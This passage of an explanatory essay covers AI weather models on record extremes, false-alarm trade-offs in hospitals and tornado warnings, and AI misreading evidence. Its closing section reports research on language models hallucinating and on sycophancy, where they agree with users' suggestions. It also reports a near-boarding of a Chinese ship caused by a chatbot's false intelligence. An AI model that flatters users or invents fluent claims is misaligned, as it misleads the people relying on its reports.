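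GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all from 2023, are deterministic, so they have the problem with averages described above. Two studies from October 2026 argue that much of the result comes from this problem and from the choice of data used to check the forecasts.

Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose that an ideal forecast gives the mean, μ, of the possible temperatures, and that the outcomes follow a bell curve around it with standard deviation σ. If someone later picks out only the days when the temperature exceeded some record r, the average shortfall of the forecast on those days is

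E[Y − μ | Y > r] = σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (r − μ)/σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. With a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, the forecast falls short by 3.1 degrees on days above 40°C and by 4.7 degrees on days above 42°C. Nothing is wrong with the forecast. Choosing the days by their outcome creates an error that grows with the threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues conclude that growing errors do not by themselves show a failure to extrapolate.

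This argument is correct, but it does not fully answer Zhang and colleagues. Selecting extreme days should also make a good physics-based forecast look worse, yet HRES's errors grew much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues also anticipated the problem. They repeated part of the comparison on cases in which both forecasts had predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

The choice of reference data is a more damaging objection. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and checked each standard AI model against ERA5, the kind of data it was trained on, and HRES against the European centre's own operational analysis. When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked all the models against the same data for 2020, on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature records depended on which data they used. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when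 checked against ERA5, but HRES was the best when checked against the operational analysis. HRES had smaller errors on the observed wind records with either dataset. So the finding that AI models are worse at forecasting the strength of record winds looks solid, but the finding about temperature does not.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

The two October studies also tested newer, probabilistic models. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it did not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored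 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast scored 21 per cent better.

Some heat records were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble, so a forecaster would have had no sign of them. Depending on the lead time, this happened with 39 to 45 per cent of records for the physics-based ensemble, 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast and 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. During the heatwave of July 2022, London's temperature on the 19th was above every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in forecasts made 12 hours beforehand, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to values near it.

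Two findings make the gap less dramatic. A simple statistical correction, of a kind many weather services already apply, reduced the share of records hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble to between 9 and 16 per cent, although the ensemble's probabilities remained worse than those of the AI models. When the researchers used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead of the European centre's analysis, half of the records were hotter than every AI forecast, and 62 to 63 per cent were hotter than every physics-based forecast. Both systems therefore missed at least half the records in the station readings, which are closer to the temperatures people experience.

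Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind events in 2022. They measured the margin by which each event exceeded the old record in units of local year-to-year variation. When checked against ERA5, the AI models predicted heat and cold better than the physics-based ensemble at almost every margin and lead time, and their relative advantage on heat grew with the margin. Results for wind were mixed, and one small model did worse throughout.

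Two days ahead, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly any better at forecasting the records that did occur, which matters for a warning system. When records were broken by two units or more, three of the four AI models did slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble, although this comparison rests on only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. For cold, the AI models did improve forecasts of the most extreme events themselves.

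Whether fewer false alarms are worth more than fewer misses depends on how much it costs to act on a warning. Messori and colleagues cite a study that compared the European centre's AI model with HRES on this basis. HRES missed a smaller share of events and was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the losses it prevents, while the AI model was more valuable where protection is expensive.

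A review of 73 studies by Messori and colleagues, published in November 2026, still found that physics-based models do better on record-breaking events. But the review covers only journal articles, so it omits the October studies, and almost all the tests on records it includes used deterministic models. For heat, the newer evidence is strong enough to set aside the general claim that AI cannot forecast beyond the local record. Wessel and colleagues leave the question open for cyclones and extreme rain, where there are far fewer cases.

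### Hurricane Isaias

Cyclones show most clearly how a forecast can be excellent in one respect and weak in another. Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, in October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least 24 hours too late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The more accurate timing was a gain for public safety, because a town that expects a hurricane on the wrong day may begin its evacuation too late.

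DeepMind's forecast of the storm's strength was less accurate than the official forecast from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters combine several models. Lowry writes that physics-based models had tended to forecast a weaker storm than the AI models, so the official forecast's greater accuracy does not show that physics-based models did better on strength.

Isaias was also not extreme in this section's sense, because Category 2 hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico have many precedents. A cyclone's path also depends largely on large-scale winds that are not rare. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast the tracks well. So Isaias is good evidence that AI improves track forecasts, but little evidence about how AI would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

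Chalumeau and colleagues found the same difference between path and strength forecasts in a larger test of three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. For 2025, they compared FGN, the DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on the 41 storms that had enough usable forecasts. FGN forecast the storm's location more accurately for about 90 per cent of them. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strength of those winds, except at long lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

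The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and FGN and GenCast both learned from it before Google trained them further on the European centre's more detailed analyses. After that further training, their winds were still close to those in ERA5. If ERA5 is the reason, the models are reproducing an error in their data, and better cyclone data would help even if the models got no better at extrapolating.

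Rainfall forecasts can show the same pattern. In July 2021, a storm in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national record for rainfall in one hour. In a study that Messori and colleagues describe, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started when the storm did. Officials who rely on such a forecast can send rescue teams to the right city and still expect the drains to handle the water.

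### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

Giving more weight to the strongest storms in the archive can improve forecasts of rare events already in it, but cannot help with storms more extreme than any it contains. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues therefore both propose supplying the missing examples by adding extremes simulated by physics-based models to the training data.

A climate model can run for thousands of simulated years and produce heatwaves and cyclones that are physically possible but have not happened. Most of that computing time goes to simulating ordinary weather, so researchers have looked for methods that need less of it. In ensemble boosting, they rerun the model many times from a point shortly before a simulated extreme, making tiny changes, some of which lead to an even worse event. In rare-event sampling, they run many simulations side by side, stop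 those heading for ordinary weather, and copy those heading for an extreme. Sun and colleagues suggest that a fast AI model could roughly predict which simulations to copy, while the physics-based model would still simulate the storms.

The best evidence that adding artificial storms to the training data would work comes from comparing versions of FourCastNet, since those trained on strong cyclones did forecast Category 5 storms. The cyclones in that training data were reconstructions of real storms, however, and a model trained on simulated ones may learn the simulator's mistakes. It is also unclear how to insert an artificial cyclone into a realistic global atmosphere without creating conditions that could not occur together. Inventing the storms with generative AI would be easier, but nobody has shown that such models can produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data. Messori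 and colleagues write that training on simulations of warmer climates remains largely untested.

More evidence supports hybrid systems, some of which use an AI model for the large-scale flow and a physics-based model for the local detail. In one study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers ran a regional physics-based model inside a global forecast. According to Messori and colleagues, this gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 3 days ahead when the global forecast came from a conventional model, and up to 8.5 days ahead when it came from the AI model Pangu-Weather.

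Both remedies depend on physics-based models. A weather service that shut down its physics-based model to save money would also lose the ability to simulate extremes that have not yet happened.

### New wars and banking crises

Weather forecasters can fall back on equations they trust. Epidemiologists also have equations for how an infection spreads, but with a new disease nobody knows what numbers to put into them until people have fallen ill. Google Flu Trends had no such equations, and it largely missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. No equations for wars or banking crises are comparably reliable.

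In conflict forecasting, the equivalent of an unprecedented storm is a war in a country that has long been at peace. High average scores can hide failure here too. Suppose 20 countries are at war this year, and next year all 20 wars continue and a new one begins. A forecast that repeats this year's list detects 20 of the 21 wars, a sensitivity of 95 per cent, but misses the new war, the only one people needed to be warned about.

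*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) tested forecasts separately for countries with and without recent violence. Recent violence strongly predicts more violence, so a model that uses a country's recent history does well where there has been fighting. That history is of little use in a peaceful country, because the count of recent deaths is zero both in stable places and in places about to collapse. Adding data on news topics, which software extracted from more than four million newspaper articles, improved forecasts for countries without recent violence, although outbreaks there are so rare that precise warnings remain difficult. The news probably helps for the same reason that Atlantic hurricanes helped with Pacific ones: a country with no recent war may still resemble other countries in the months before their wars began.

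Evidence is mixed on whether machine learning improves predictions of financial crises. *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) used 45 years of data from advanced economies to compare several machine-learning methods with logistic regression, a much older technique that turns a weighted sum of a few indicators into a probability. The machine-learning methods fitted past crises very closely. But when each model could use only data available before the forecast date, logistic regression did better. It would have given warning of the 2007–08 crisis in many countries.

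*Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite with data for 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of its machine-learning models beat logistic regression. One reason is probably that the data covered a much longer period with more crises. Another is that some of the tests let the models learn from crises that came after the one they were predicting, although machine learning also did well when it could learn only from earlier data. The stricter test is more relevant to a supervisor, who never has later crises to learn from.

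A random forest, a popular method that both Mueller and Rauh and the financial researchers used, combines many decision trees that sort cases by questions such as whether credit grew by more than 10 per cent. Once growth is above the highest cut-off in the trees, any further increase makes no difference to the forecast. In logistic regression, the estimated risk keeps rising with credit growth. That may also be wrong, but a boom larger than any in the data at least gets a higher risk estimate than the largest one so far.

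The lesson from weather therefore applies more strongly in these fields, although there is less evidence for it. The atmosphere obeys the same laws as it did in 1979, whereas banks change their products and regulators change the rules after every crisis, so even an old pattern may stop holding. Zhang and colleagues could test their models on almost 250,000 records from a single year. A finance ministry has at most a few dozen crises in comparable countries to test on, and it may have to wait decades for another crisis to learn whether its model can recognise a new kind.

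## False alarms, alert thresholds and alert fatigue

When a danger is rare, a model has few examples to learn from, and most of its alarms will be false even if the model is good. Suppose that an event happens in 1 week out of 1,000, and that a warning system detects 90 per cent of events and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the weeks without one. In 100,000 weeks there will be 100 events, and the system will detect 90 of them. It will also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 weeks, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, will be real.

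The general formula is

positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate. When b is small, the result depends mostly on f. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would increase the share of real alarms only from 8 to 9 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would increase it to 47 per cent.

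A country watching for one such event would get an alarm about every 21 months, which most people could tolerate. But AI makes it easy to watch many places at once. A ministry that ran the same system separately for 200 districts would get about two alarms a week, and its staff would soon learn that nearly all of them are false.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Meteorologists use the cost–loss rule to work out when, and Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it through Aesop's fable. Let p be the probability that there is a wolf, C the cost to the villagers of running to the field, and L the value of the sheep they would lose by staying at home. Staying at home costs p × L on average and running costs C, so the villagers should run when

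p > C / L

Roulston and Smith priced an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three sheep at $600. Because the work was worth a tenth as much as the sheep, the boy who cried wolf should have called for help whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was at least 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then have been false.

Disasters often have lower ratios than that. If protecting a district costs $1 million and avoids a loss of $50 million, the threshold is 2 per cent, and the 8 per cent alarm is well above it. Acting on twelve such alarms would cost $12 million and prevent, on average, one loss of $50 million. However, if the event happened in only 1 week out of 10,000, fewer than 1 per cent of the same system's alarms would be real, and the district would save money by ignoring them.

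Each possible response has its own threshold. A phone call to a district hospital takes little effort, so a very doubtful alarm can justify one, while an evacuation needs much stronger evidence. In a nuclear warning system, responding to a false alarm could start a war, so the threshold for launching weapons would have to be close to certainty.

The rule minimises the average cost, but a government may care more about avoiding ruin. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that this priority justifies more false alarms. In one example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false-positive rate of 8 per cent gives the lowest average loss over a month, but a rate of 23 per cent is best for limiting losses in an unusually bad month. Moving to the higher rate raises the share of hazards detected from just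 under half to three-quarters, but lowers the share of alarms that are real from about one in six to one in ten.

All of this assumes that people respond to every alarm. They may stop after a few false ones, as the villagers in Aesop's fable did after two or three. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real.

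Roulston and Smith therefore added a compliance rate, q, to the rule. They assumed that fewer people respond when the agency warns at lower probabilities, because more of its warnings are then false:

q = tᵏ

The agency issues a warning when the probability of danger reaches the threshold t, and k measures how much people dislike false alarms. If k is 0, everyone always responds. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01 and a mild dislike of false alarms (k = 0.2), only 40 per cent of people would respond if the threshold were 1 per cent. Raising it to about 30 per cent would increase the response rate to 79 per cent and halve the average total cost, but the agency would no longer warn of many real dangers.

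That result came from a case in which confident forecasts were common. When the event was rare and people strongly disliked false alarms, adjusting the threshold reduced costs by less than 5 per cent, because people responded only to near-certain warnings, which the agency could hardly ever give. An agency also can't use the model to decide where to set its threshold, because Roulston and Smith chose the formula for compliance themselves, and they write that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. They would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let users apply their own thresholds. That would suit a port or a power company, but whoever operates a public siren still has to choose a single threshold for sounding it.

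### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Much of the measured evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software can record each alert and the clinician's response. In intensive care, fewer than 23 per cent of alarms call for any action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

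In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York for three and a half years. The clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per patient visit, they were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

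The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Nor did clinicians gradually tire of a new reminder in the months after its launch, although the researchers could test this on only six reminders. So the fatigue seems to have come from sorting through many alerts at once, including ones already seen, rather than from growing used to an alert over time. The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so some of the difference between them may be due to the kind of patients they had. The reminders followed fixed rules and involved no AI.

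AI has not removed the problem, as tests of software that predicts sepsis show. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18 per cent of all patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, 12 per cent of the patients flagged in that test had sepsis. The model also gave doctors little new information, because only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly.

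Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in four US health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model detected 60 per cent of cases (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Two other groups, both in Massachusetts, tested it while hiding its scores from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026), and Tuttle, Maas and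 colleagues did it at Tufts Medicine (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

| Test | Hospital visits | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, University of Michigan | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 82% | 11% |
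| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is an improvement. When Wong and colleagues set the old one to the same sensitivity in the same hospitals, only 7 to 14 per cent of its alarms were real. But most of the new version's alarms are still false, largely because sepsis is uncommon. Dutta and colleagues found it in 2.9 per cent of visits. With that base rate, their sensitivity of 82 per cent and their false-positive rate of 19 per cent, the formula above gives the 11 per cent share of real alarms in the table. They also tried the sepsis definition that US hospital quality reporting is based on, which only 1.2 per cent of visits met. The model was better at distinguishing these patients from the rest, but the share of real alarms fell to about 7 per cent.

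The table counts each patient once, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can raise an alert each time. If every alert is counted, the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found about 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when they counted by patient. A buyer who sees only the per-patient figure will underestimate how many alerts staff must handle.

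The three studies of version 2 show how many alarms staff would have to deal with, and Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians might begin to ignore them. None of the three studies measured whether this happened, or whether version 2 saved lives.

### From hospital staff to the public

Like hospital clinicians, analysts in a national monitoring centre go through many alerts in a shift, often including repeats, and can check one with fairly little effort by opening a report or making a call. The hospital evidence on the number of alerts and on repetition therefore probably applies to them too, whether the alerts come from AI or from fixed rules.

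This evidence is much less informative about the public. A family may hear a siren a few times a year, cannot easily check the evidence behind it, and may have to spend the night in a shelter if it responds. National disasters are also far rarer than sepsis. The lowest false-positive rate in Wong and colleagues' study was 4 per cent. If a system with that rate and a sensitivity of 60 per cent monitored for an event that happens in 1 week out of 1,000, only 1.5 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

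Tornado warnings in the United States give better evidence of how the public responds to false alarms. Human forecasters issue them, and about three-quarters are false. Weather agencies call this share of warnings the *false-alarm ratio*. It is easily confused with the false-positive rate, which is usually far lower.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regional differences in the false alarm ratio to test whether false alarms increase casualties. They compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the advance warning. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, an increase that Trainor, Nagele and colleagues put at 29 to 40 per cent in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. That is a large effect, but the data record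 only deaths and injuries, not whether people had ignored the warning.

Within a month of a severe storm that forecasters had warned about, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18 per cent.

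The same survey gives a reason for doubt. About 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50 per cent. Respondents' ratings did not predict whether they acted, and did not depend on the county's actual ratio once the researchers controlled for other factors. People could still have learned from false alarms without being able to say how many there had been. But counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having weaker tornadoes that people fear less. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

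*Cry Wolf Effect*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, reports no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. On average, respondents guessed that 39 per cent of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. Roughly 30 per cent lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found, at least among these respondents. But false-alarm ratios were high almost everywhere in the sample, and people may misremember what they did or say what they think they should have done.

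People who thought false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice when nothing happens. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent of respondents agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent agreed that they would second-guess future warnings. Respondents could agree with both statements, and their answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

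Research on other hazards is similarly mixed. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found false alarms did not reduce response. Lim and colleagues describe research in which a lower false-alarm ratio did not significantly change compliance with winter weather warnings. They also cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future tornadoes.

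An agency that raises its alert threshold to protect public trust may lose some of that trust by missing more events. It also detects fewer events immediately, while the gain in public compliance may be small. In the United States, for example, Lim and colleagues report that the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings has fallen since 2012 as forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, but the share of tornadoes detected and the length of advance warning have fallen too.

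The weather broadcaster James Spann believes the change was needed. Almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false before the tornadoes of 2011, and Spann told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that these false alarms had killed people. The studies don't rule that out, but they don't support assuming that the public responds to warnings the way a nurse responds to dozens of alarms a shift.

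### Using AI to filter alarms

A more accurate model can reduce false alarms without missing more events. Epic's second version did this compared with its first, and so did the newest AI weather models for record heat. But a filter added to an existing alarm system receives only the alarms that system has already raised, so it cannot recover events the system missed and may discard some that the system caught.

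Suppose an AI filter screens the 1,089 alarms in the example at the start of this section and discards 90 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the true ones. Staff now see 181 alarms, and 45 per cent of them are real. But misses rise from 10 to 19 in every 100 events. The staff will notice that their work has improved, but nobody will see the nine extra misses unless someone checks the discarded alarms.

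The cost–loss rule shows whether the filter is worthwhile. The filter has discarded 908 alarms, of which 9, or about 1 per cent, were real. If acting on an alarm costs a fiftieth of the loss, discarding them was right, because their probability of being real is below the 2 per cent threshold. If the loss is more than about 100 times the cost, the filter does more harm than good, unless the lighter load makes staff respond better to the remaining alarms. An institution can do this calculation only if it knows how many of the discarded alarms were real.

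Studies of alert filters often don't report how many real events the filters miss. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* describes an algorithm that removed faulty readings and brief or minor deviations from the data of patients who had left hospital. The median number of alerts fell from 74 to 5 per patient per day. A nurse could realistically respond to five, but the researchers could not tell whether the remaining alerts still identified the patients who were getting worse.

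The Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared MedAware, an AI system for detecting medication errors, with its older rule-based system. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware raised close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. If "five times more clinically relevant" refers to the share of alerts that were relevant, as seems likely, the number of relevant alerts fell by about 95 per cent. Some of the lost alerts may have been repeats or minor problems, but the comparison does not show whether any were serious.

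MedAware also finds errors that fixed rules miss. In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have raised 68 per cent of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80 per cent of a random sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. A hospital might therefore do best to run MedAware alongside a few fixed rules for the most dangerous errors.

A good argument for letting AI filter alarms, even when it loses some true ones, is that overloaded people already filter them, and do it badly. Clinicians in a study by Ancker and colleagues accepted fewer than 1 per cent of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Many of the rejections may have been justified, but someone who rejects nearly every warning is unlikely to notice one that matters. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that staff in some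 hospitals deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had worn them out. A fair test would compare the alarms an AI filter misses with those that tired staff miss, rather than assume that staff read every alert carefully.

Developers can conveniently train a filter on records of which alerts staff accepted and which they dismissed, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that filters trained this way may perpetuate poor decisions. If exhausted analysts dismissed early reports of an outbreak, the filter would learn to hide similar reports from later analysts. Training on what later happened to the patient or the district would avoid this, but someone would have to collect that information. There is also little evidence so far on how well filters transfer between institutions. *Integrating clinical decision support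 systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that AI systems that learn from each prescriber's responses have proved feasible only in single-site studies.

Removing repeated alerts seems the safest form of filtering, since Ancker and colleagues found that repeats greatly reduce attention. Many hospitals do this without AI, using a timer that mutes further alerts about a patient for some hours. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute for the sepsis model and found that it left far fewer alerts, though most were still false.

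Tuttle and colleagues tested how the same mute affected the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a case that leads to sepsis than to one that does not. Guessing would score 0.5. When each prediction was counted separately, the model scored 0.62 without the mute and 0.53 with it. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an alert too early, and the mute then silenced alerts closer to onset, when doctors most needed them. A health ministry that muted a district for a month after one false outbreak report would run the same risk. A better filter might let a repeat alarm through if the evidence has strengthened since the last one, though Tuttle and colleagues did not test that.

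## When AI misreads the evidence and people trust it

An AI system can detect a real danger and still describe it wrongly. Suppose a provincial newspaper reports that 12 people in one village have died after a short illness, that a local doctor suspects a contaminated well, and that laboratory tests are unfinished. Software correctly picks this article out of thousands, but a language model then summarises it for the health ministry as "12 dead of cholera". The ministry may then send rehydration salts to a village that needs isolation wards. If the system were scored only on hits and misses, this alarm would still count as a hit, because there was an outbreak.

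Detection comes down to alarm or no alarm, but an interpretation can be wrong in many more ways.

### How a language model gets the meaning wrong

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Its training data contain many outbreak reports, most of which name a disease. If the newspaper article doesn't name one, the model can easily add "cholera", because the word fits and nothing in the procedure requires it to come from the article. Researchers call such an invented detail a hallucination.

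Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers make the problem worse by the way they score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, a guess then earns on average

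p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the 30 per cent guess would lose 1.8 points on average. A ministry could score its own tools this way and choose t according to how much a false alarm would cost.

Summaries can also lose the doubts in the original. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models turned cautious findings into broader claims, even when asked for accuracy. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those written by people. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. In the village example, though, the words most at risk are "suspects" and "has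 not finished its tests", which the ministry most needs.

A model may also favour the interpretation its user suggested, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced it partly to training, because developers train the models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

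The earlier formula for positive predictive value shows why this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a cargo is dangerous. If a good tool flags 90 per cent of dangerous cargoes and 10 per cent of harmless ones, a flag raises that probability to 69 per cent. A tool that confirms the analyst's suspicion 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the cargo is dangerous, has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 90 per cent. Its flag should leave the probability at 20 per cent, but an analyst who mistakes it for the good tool will still raise the probability to 69 per cent.

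In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of three numbers. Those who received unbiased examples found the rule five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The researchers compare the chatbot's effect to that of confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth" (quoted in Washington Technology, *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, 2026).

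Fluent writing makes all these errors harder to notice. A tired analyst who can't identify a disease will usually leave a gap or a question mark that a colleague will see, but a language model writes an invented sentence as smoothly as a true one. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

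### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce the report. CNN's article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on four anonymous sources.

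According to those sources, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

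The military began planning an interception. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

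Other news outlets disagree about what the analyst did. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst. CNN's wording, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), resolves the disagreement, because it says officials examined a report "put together by a special operations command analyst". So the chatbot made the error, the analyst passed it on, and other people caught it.

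Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that they declined. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Without knowing which model was used, nobody can say how likely the best current models are to make the same mistake.

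The chatbot's use of both public and secret information may have made the error more convincing. A commander who reads that two kinds of intelligence support a conclusion may think that two sources agree, when a single program has read both and drawn one inference. The second use of AI then removed another clue to where the conclusion came from, since a pasted chatbot answer would have looked like one. The commanders did not know that AI was involved, so they could not apply any doubts they had about it.

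People prevented the boarding only after the aircraft had taken off, and the check seems to have depended on somebody deciding to look again. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them. In January 2026, the Pentagon released a strategy to give AI models to all three million of its military and civilian personnel. With that many users, even a rare error of this kind would occur regularly.

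### Nuclear false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

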